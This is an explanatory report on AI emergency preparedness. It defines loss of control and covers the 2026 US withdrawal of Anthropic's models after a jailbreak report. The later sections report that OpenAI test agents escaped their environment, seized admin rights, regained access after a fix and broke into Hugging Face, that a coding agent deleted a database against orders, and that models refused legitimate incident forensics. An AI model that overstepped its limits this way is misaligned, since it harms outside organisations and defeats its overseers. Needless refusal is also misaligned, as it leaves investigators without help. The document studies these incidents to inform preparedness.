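# Preparing institutions for sudden, unintended and dangerous AI capabilities

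## Sudden capabilities, loss of control and preparedness: the terms

AI emergency preparedness means putting plans, trained people, legal powers and equipment in place before an artificial intelligence system does something dangerous and unexpected. Governments have long made such arrangements for epidemics and terrorist attacks, but only recently for AI. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for them in the United States. It borrowed from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials have to prepare without knowing what the next threat will be or when it will come, and pointed out that the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI.

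The systems at issue are general-purpose models, which learn from very large amounts of text and other data and can then write, program, answer questions and, when run as "agents", carry out tasks on a computer. A developer chooses the data, computing power and training method but does not program the model's abilities directly, so it has to test the model to find out what it can do. Even after testing, a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, may not know everything its model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, warns that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release, in part because models increasingly behave differently in tests than in real use.

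### Unintended and unexpected

A capability event is the discovery that an AI system can do something dangerous that its developer or the authorities had not expected at that time. A possible example is the cyber abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which the next section discusses. Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A capability event can happen without loss of control, for example if a tester finds that a model on a sealed test network can break into computers nobody thought it could break into, but its developer can still switch it off. Loss of control could also happen without a capability event, if systems with no surprising abilities interact faster than any human supervisor can follow.

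A capability is unintended if nobody aimed at it, and unexpected if nobody forecast it. Suppose a company trains a model to be a good programmer. The model will probably also become good at finding security flaws, since both skills involve reading code for mistakes. The company never aimed to build a hacking tool, but a competent forecaster would have predicted one. Now suppose another company sets out to build a model that finds security flaws and succeeds two years ahead of every forecast. That result is intended but unexpected, and it is the one for which the authorities have no plan. Whether a capability was intended matters when assigning blame. Readiness depends on who expected it, and a developer may know about a capability months before a ministry does.

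### How steady progress can look sudden

Some surprises come from arithmetic. Take a task of 20 steps, such as an intrusion into a company's network, that succeeds only if every step does. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *t* steps with probability *p^t*. At 90% reliability per step, 20 steps succeed about 12% of the time. At 99%, they succeed about 82% of the time. A tester who scored only complete intrusions would see a system that nearly always failed become one that usually worked. A tester who logged single steps would see a rise of nine percentage points. (The rise is less modest than it sounds. The error rate has fallen tenfold.)

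*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) inverts the same relation to find how long a task can be before the success rate drops below a chosen level *s*. This length is roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), which rises steeply as *p* approaches 1.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 20-step task | Longest task with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 steps |
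| 90% | 12% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 692 steps |

The formula assumes that reliability stays constant and that a system never repairs its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested how far real models depart from this. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then told it which words to look up and had it keep a running total, so that the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy on single steps also declined as the task went on. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell.

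Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason this way, failed at even four steps in one go, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100. Extrapolating smoothly from model size would not have predicted that difference, because it came from a change of method.

In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that larger models have but small ones lack, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models' results. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the apparent jumps might result from how abilities are measured. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the disagreement, a test that accepts only an exactly correct answer shows a sharp jump, while measures of the probability a model assigns to the right answer improve smoothly.

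The answer explains many of the jumps, but not all. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Wei and colleagues had already raised the choice of metric, and a few tasks, including French-to-English translation, still showed a jump when partial answers earned credit. Another objection is practical, since people often care about an all-or-nothing result, such as whether an attacker gets into a network. Google DeepMind's researchers concede this objection in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

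Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a third explanation that fits neither camp well. They trained many copies of the same model from different random starting points. In one experiment they partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies failed. At 10% the copies split into two groups, one that had learned the answer format and one that had not, and above 20% all of them succeeded. The split remained when they used a continuous measure of performance. So the jump in any single model was real, but the chance of getting a model that had made the jump changed gradually. The evidence comes from small or partly reset models, because retraining the largest ones many times is too expensive. If the finding carries over, a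 frontier developer that trains its largest model once can learn from its earlier models only how likely the new one is to make such a jump.

Average performance over many tasks is fairly predictable, and the DeepMind researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from chance level to above 90% on a task in one step of scaling. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) goes further, calling the trend steady and concluding that institutions can plan for it. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that most individual tasks follow no predictable scaling law. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) did predict when particular abilities would appear in individual training runs, but only in small models and for abilities whose internal precursors researchers already knew.

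A government can therefore count on next year's models being more capable, but it will probably not know which dangerous ability comes first. The timing is also uncertain. The DeepMind researchers expect progress to be smooth relative to computing power, data and research effort, but not relative to calendar time. If AI systems take over much of the research, a great deal of progress could happen within a few months. The researchers also think crash efforts after each surprise are too expensive to be a general strategy.

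### Three definitions of loss of control

The strict sense given above comes from Bengio and colleagues. They distinguish it from the unintended behaviour of present systems and from "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their oversight no longer has any effect. Experts disagree about whether active loss of control will ever occur. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch them in time.

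*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, sets a lower threshold. Under its definition, control fails when human oversight does not adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI and the consequences are unintended and "potentially catastrophic". The catastrophe need not happen, and the definition does not include how hard recovery would be.

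Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A Deviation does some harm but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. They place the border between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic losses, a figure from a 2011 US assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation.

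In one of their examples, a coding agent wiped an entire production database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. It does under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It does not under the International AI Safety Report, because the user easily regained control. On Apollo's scale it is a Deviation. Under RAND's wording the case is arguable, because oversight plainly failed but whether the consequences were potentially catastrophic depends on what the database was for. An emergency office that used the European wording as its trigger might convene every week, while one that used the International AI Safety Report's definition would not have been alerted to this case.

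If the same agent copied itself onto rented servers, and removing it took a month and cost $5 billion, that would be Bounded loss of control. It would also meet the 2026 definition of Bengio and colleagues. The 2025 edition of their report required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues noted that this left open whether a case where recovery was possible but very costly would qualify. Under the 2026 wording, it does.

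Stix and colleagues describe the Apollo scale as having two axes, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but they used the same dollar estimate for both. As a result, a program that copies itself widely and resists removal but does little damage would rank low, even though it might be the best warning anyone gets. The scale is also based on only 12 concrete scenarios, drawn from 130 works, and they do not present its boundaries as exact.

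Still, degrees are useful for planning. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, argues that each degree calls for different legal duties and responses, and that treating them alike leads to overreaction to small failures and too little preparation for large ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also uses graded levels, and predicts that control will slip gradually rather than all at once. The strict definition describes the disaster well but is little use as a warning, because by the time recovery has become extremely costly, the easier chances to act have passed. Below, "loss of control" has the strict sense unless labelled otherwise.

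### From detection to recovery

Computer security teams handled incidents in a set order of stages long before AI agents existed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adapts the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's version. Detection comes first, followed by verification that the alarm is real. Escalation then brings the news to someone with the authority to act, and containment stops the event from spreading or doing further harm. Responders next remove the cause. The last stage is recovery, in which they repair whatever the event and the response have damaged.

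RAND's 2025 findings mainly concern the early stages. Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. Models that outsiders can download and modify were even harder to monitor. The companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

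*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that most legal thresholds are triggered too late. According to the paper, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, usually require harm before a duty to report arises. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, does not have to be reported until someone suffers injury or loss. The developer may detect the theft but never learn of the harm, because it happens on other people's machines. International health rules, by contrast, require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

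Gomez and colleagues built criteria with similar early triggers and applied them to ten incidents. A state's AI-assisted espionage campaign led to immediate escalation, an autonomous agent acting against its instructions produced only an alert, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin was excluded. Ten cases picked by the designers are a limited test, but the result suggests that early triggers alone do not make an alarm sensitive.

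Containment and removal of the cause are separate stages because a contained system may still be present. Gruetzemacher warns that if operators reconnect a network while dormant copies of a program remain on it, they face the same threat again. He also holds that a response should work even where detection and verification work poorly. That seems right for a circuit breaker, a stop that triggers at a preset limit without waiting for a human decision. It is hard to believe of measures that need a minister's signature, and Somani and colleagues suggest that detection matters, because containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

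All of these stages begin after something has gone wrong, which separates preparedness from prevention. Prevention makes an event less likely, while preparedness makes the response faster or better once it happens. Much of the literature does not distinguish the two. Wasil and colleagues define emergency preparedness as efforts to "predict, detect, or prevent" emergencies, and their recommendations range from a hotline and regular drills, which are preparedness, to the protection of model weights, which is mostly prevention. Protecting weights also keeps later responses possible, because a government cannot recall a model that thieves have copied. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) lists incident response as a separate capacity from the ability to spot new risks and to adapt policy.

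Bengio and colleagues conclude that managing loss of control could require substantial preparation in advance. They acknowledge that governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but that waiting for proof may leave people exposed. No-regret measures partly address the objection that nobody knows what to prepare for, because they are worth taking whatever the cause of an event proves to be. Examples include tested backups and surge capacity, meaning experts and resources that a government can bring into a response within days.

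### Five questions for comparing cases

AI has a short record of emergencies, and people draw analogies to older ones involving viruses, reactors and stock exchanges. Asking the same five questions about each emergency makes them comparable.

The detection lag is the time between the start of an event and the moment when someone able to act learns of it. Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model that it has not released, can lengthen the lag because no outside user can notice the problem. A covert programme, whose existence or real purpose is hidden from outsiders, can lengthen it much more.

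Attribution means establishing who or what caused an event and whether it was deliberate. An intrusion by an AI agent may look the same to the victim whether a criminal directed the agent or it broke in without anyone intending it, but the victim would need to contact the police in the first case and the developer in the second.

It also matters whether the hazard adapted to the response, and Gruetzemacher builds his scheme on this difference. A circuit breaker suits automated systems caught in a harmful loop, because they stop when someone breaks the loop. A system that works against its operators may hide or wait, and a shutdown method that worked once may not work again. Many historical analogies are weakest on this point. A reactor, for example, does not change its behaviour to defeat the people trying to shut it down.

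The means to stop the event may belong to the developer, a cloud company that rents out the computers, a network operator or a state, and the body that detects the event may be none of these. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control as relative, since one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. A ministry that has to ask a foreign company to switch off a model has lost control in this sense, even if the company answers within the hour.

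The last question is how much harm stopping it caused. Withdrawing one model inconveniences its users, but cutting off a network or a power supply can do more damage than the event itself. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect the harm from it to be manageable, so he counts reserves of food and medicine as part of preparing for an AI emergency.

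## Claude Mythos Preview and the US withdrawal order of June 2026

On 7 April 2026 the San Francisco company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks the company had used it to find thousands of "zero-days", flaws unknown to a program's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone undetected for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

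### A by-product of programming skill

Anthropic attributes the ability to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (ypyl, 2026) summarises a more technical post in which Anthropic says the ability came from general improvements, not from targeted training. Mythos Preview is therefore close to the hypothetical programming model in the previous section.

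Opinions differed at first on how big the jump was. Anthropic's system card for the model reports a "striking leap" in test scores over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic's security testers in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, called the model's skill at turning flaws into working attacks a "step-change". Some outsiders replied that the model did not seem notably better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The research group Epoch AI traced part of this disagreement to confusion between two versions of the model. Some tests had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one.

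It is less clear that the ability was unexpected. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, so people in the industry can hardly have been astonished. The White House, however, visibly changed course. President Trump set out on his first day in office to free AI from government constraints, but by early May his staff were preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). That is hard to explain if officials had expected such a model. Mythos Preview was therefore probably a capability event for the authorities, but perhaps not for its developer. The detection lag seems to have been a matter of weeks, and it was short because the developer chose to tell the authorities.

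Anthropic restricted access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use. It expected less careful developers to have equally capable models soon, and wanted the participants to find and fix flaws in their own software first. A private company therefore decided, in consultation with US officials, which organisations could prepare.

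### From a small test network to a hardened one

The best measurements of how fast this ability grew come from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models on simulated company networks. Taking over one of these networks, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. One would expect complete takeovers to rise faster than average progress on a task this long, because a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing all of them.

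The AI Security Institute later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second network, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks were small and had no active defenders. The model started with access to them and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

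To find out more, it built a harder network, Zero Energy. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that specialists spent five months on it with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They followed good security practice and did not deliberately add a way in. On 1 December the institute announced that two OpenAI models had beaten the network. It had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

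The test conditions favoured the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company's network. It is better evidence of how quickly the models have improved. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so their absence cannot explain why it failed and the newer models succeeded.

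The Mythos announcement and the Zero Energy results were less than eight months apart. OpenAI now rates Astra "Critical" for cyber abilities under its safety framework, the first model it has given that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company held back parts of the release while it strengthened protections.

### An executive order with a 60-day deadline

The main US response to Mythos Preview took eight weeks. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The main dispute was over how long the government would have a new model before other trusted partners received it. The draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The signed version set the period at 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial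 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Under the order, officials were to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers of covered models could then volunteer to give the government early access and work with it to choose the first outside users. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme, but they needed it on 12 June.

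### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later the government forced both models off the market, but not Mythos Preview. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

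That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed these conversations in *The week that changed AI*. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

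On Friday officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to an Anthropic source, at 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

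Lutnick signed the letter, but several people shared in the decision. Bessent was already leading the administration's response to Mythos. The Decoder reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called the White House meeting. President Trump approved the result, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, confirmed to a House committee in July that there was no formal review across departments and said that such letters do not require one.

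### What the Amazon researchers had found

The report that led to the withdrawal order described a way to get Fable 5 to identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating that a flaw was exploitable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company then gave the same problems to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders ask every day.

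Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and Moussouris saw the report at the company's request. But the government has offered little evidence against it. Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He did not describe any findings, and said such assessments are done at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic says that researchers from the center have since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers hold a view closer to Anthropic's than to Lutnick's.

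Officials still had reason to worry about a small breach. Anthropic had been saying publicly for two months that models of the Mythos class were too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards kept the dangerous capabilities from the public, and someone had reportedly bypassed those safeguards.

Anthropic's answer depends on how the safeguards work. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, screen requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. The company set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A narrow jailbreak may get a request through that margin without enabling anything harmful, whereas a "universal" jailbreak would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour, and nobody had found one for Fable 5. The argument is good if the margin works as described, but officials could not have checked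 that in an afternoon, and they had no agreed scale for rating the Amazon finding.

The jailbreak was probably not the only cause. Herrera and Nolan relay Washington Post reporting that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. In an older dispute, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". David Sacks, a White House adviser, denied that this dispute played any part. According to Fortune (2026), he said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario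 Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when Amodei refused.

### Nineteen days to restart

Officials went from Jassy's warning to a complete shutdown in little more than a day, but reversing it took until 1 July. Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly asking for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts believe no developer can currently build. In a 26 June letter described by Fortune (2026), Lutnick cited "significant progress" and restored access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", which were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

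By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. It had also promised the government, among other things, early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Nothing in its account suggests that the underlying model had changed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted that one official had earlier set a different condition, that the model stay locked until the government had hardened its own security systems. When the controls ended, it was unclear which of these considerations had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, so another developer in the same position would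 not know what to offer.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. In early August, officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework that the June order had called for but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

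### Speed without a standard

The government's action had some merit. It learned of a possible danger on a Thursday and had removed it by Friday night, before anyone had reported harm. Most of the legal thresholds that Gomez and colleagues criticised would not yet have been met, because they require an injury or a loss. Even critics accept part of the case. Transformer argues that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears, and the Center for American Progress grants that the action may have been legitimate. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supports a government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process grounded in technical facts.

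But this model was easy to stop. It ran on servers controlled by American companies, and its developer obeyed the order within hours despite thinking it mistaken. The danger was also human misuse, so the model was not resisting its own withdrawal. No such order can recall downloadable models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AI Security Institute estimate that these trail the leading closed models in cyber ability by only four to seven months. If that gap holds, even a permanent ban on Fable 5 would have given defenders less than a year before downloadable models matched it.

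The legal basis was weak. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that certain exports need a licence. It had often sent such letters to firms selling chips to China. This one cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Three of the department's own advisory opinions held that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. Mayer Brown grants that fears of misuse by foreign intelligence services had a factual basis. Charlie Bullock, a researcher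 at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

The unsuitable law also made the order more disruptive. Export controls sort people by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone is likely to misuse a model, and the attempt to exclude foreigners ended up excluding everyone. The Amazon report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, but the order also cut off Mythos 5, which was never open to the public. Its approved users, who were repairing software with it, lost access for two weeks. Officials had separate worries about who had been approved, but they could have exempted American infrastructure operators on the first day instead of the fifteenth.

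Another problem is the lack of any standard for such orders. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a model if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, since all current models can be jailbroken in narrow ways. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, complaining of a "vibes-based system" with no preparatory work behind it. The Center for American Progress warns that, with the rules secret, a president could clear one company's model and hold back a competitor's without giving a reason. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* is more sympathetic to officials on one point, arguing that one-off private letters may be the only tool Commerce has unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI.

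These criticisms are strong, but a government that hears a plausible warning about a model used by hundreds of millions of people may still be right to stop it first and investigate afterwards. Preparation would have shortened the investigation. Testers with an agreed severity scale could have compared Fable 5's output with that of older models over the weekend, and Anthropic would have known on Saturday what it had to fix if the conditions for release had been written down. The company has since begun drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored low on added ability. Bills now before Congress would give the government a proper power to block models.

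One person familiar with the events told Axios that the episode had created a "de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now defy the White House. Kessler made a similar point to the House committee, saying that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary scheme. OpenAI's conduct two weeks later suggests that both are right about public launches, which no company can hide. But the threat may discourage developers from disclosing what they discover in unreleased models. Officials learned in April what Mythos Preview could do because Anthropic told them, and a company that expects a 90-minute ultimatum has some reason to tell them less.

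## OpenAI's test models and the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and went to the police. OpenAI realised a week later that its own agents were responsible.

The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

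| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but staff let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI repairs an internal service that the agents had taken over, then resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents get online again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on the third day |
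| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and its report to law enforcement |
| 19 July | A new alarm at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | The two companies realise they are investigating the same event |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 28 July | OpenAI reports that agents also entered four accounts at four other services |

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June the on-call staff traced the alarm to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. That may have seemed reasonable, since a test of hacking ability will involve hacking, and an alarm can look like a normal result.

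A week later the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. Responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over the service. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they had found and brought it back early on 6 July. Less than two days later, by the first minutes of 8 July, agents were online again through a flaw nobody had known about, so the hazard did adapt to the response.

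The leaders of that repair did not know about the agents' message board, or did not see what it meant, although another team had noticed it in May. This makes the detection lag hard to state. OpenAI's discovery came nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face and about eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access in late May. But the lag, as defined earlier, ends when someone able to act learns of the event, and the staff on call on 27 June were able to act. They lacked the news from May and a clear rule for when to stop a test.

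OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though the technical report published the same day has "could have". The company already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It is unclear whether the team would then have stopped the test, given what happened in June.

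### Two investigations of one break-in

Hugging Face took about two days to detect the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring system, which uses AI to separate real alarms from noise, revealed the attack by linking several signals. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later account, reports that several security tools had already picked something up, but nobody had given their alerts enough priority. The intrusion also happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alarm reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

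By the time Hugging Face's security team cut the agents off on Monday 13 July, the agents had run their own code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

Hugging Face then had to analyze more than 17,000 logged actions. It first sent the logs to leading commercial models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Fable had returned to the market two weeks earlier with a stricter filter, though there is no evidence that the older filter would have allowed this work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and finished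 in hours what would usually take days. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was or which model it used. It treated the attack as a crime and, according to Fortune (2026), contacted the FBI before OpenAI did anything to connect the two events. Contacting the FBI was sensible, but only OpenAI could switch the agents off. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company made the connection, and the agents stayed active inside OpenAI's network for another two days.

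OpenAI found out because the agents later broke into its own systems. On 19 July they gained administrator access to part of its research cloud, which set off the alarm. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called Hugging Face, which recognised two of them from its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

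Containment at OpenAI was also slow. The company stopped the ExploitGym runs soon after the alarm and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 29 July it shut down one more version that had still been in use. A week after its first announcement, the company was still finding out how far its agents had gone. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in its update of 28 July that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four outside services. The agents had used two of the accounts for staging or storage in the attack and had only read data in the other two. A few more accounts had come up in connection with other tests.

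### What other developers found in their records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations during tests. The earliest dated from April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to The State of AI. Anthropic therefore took about three months to detect the earliest case, and it might have taken longer if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident.

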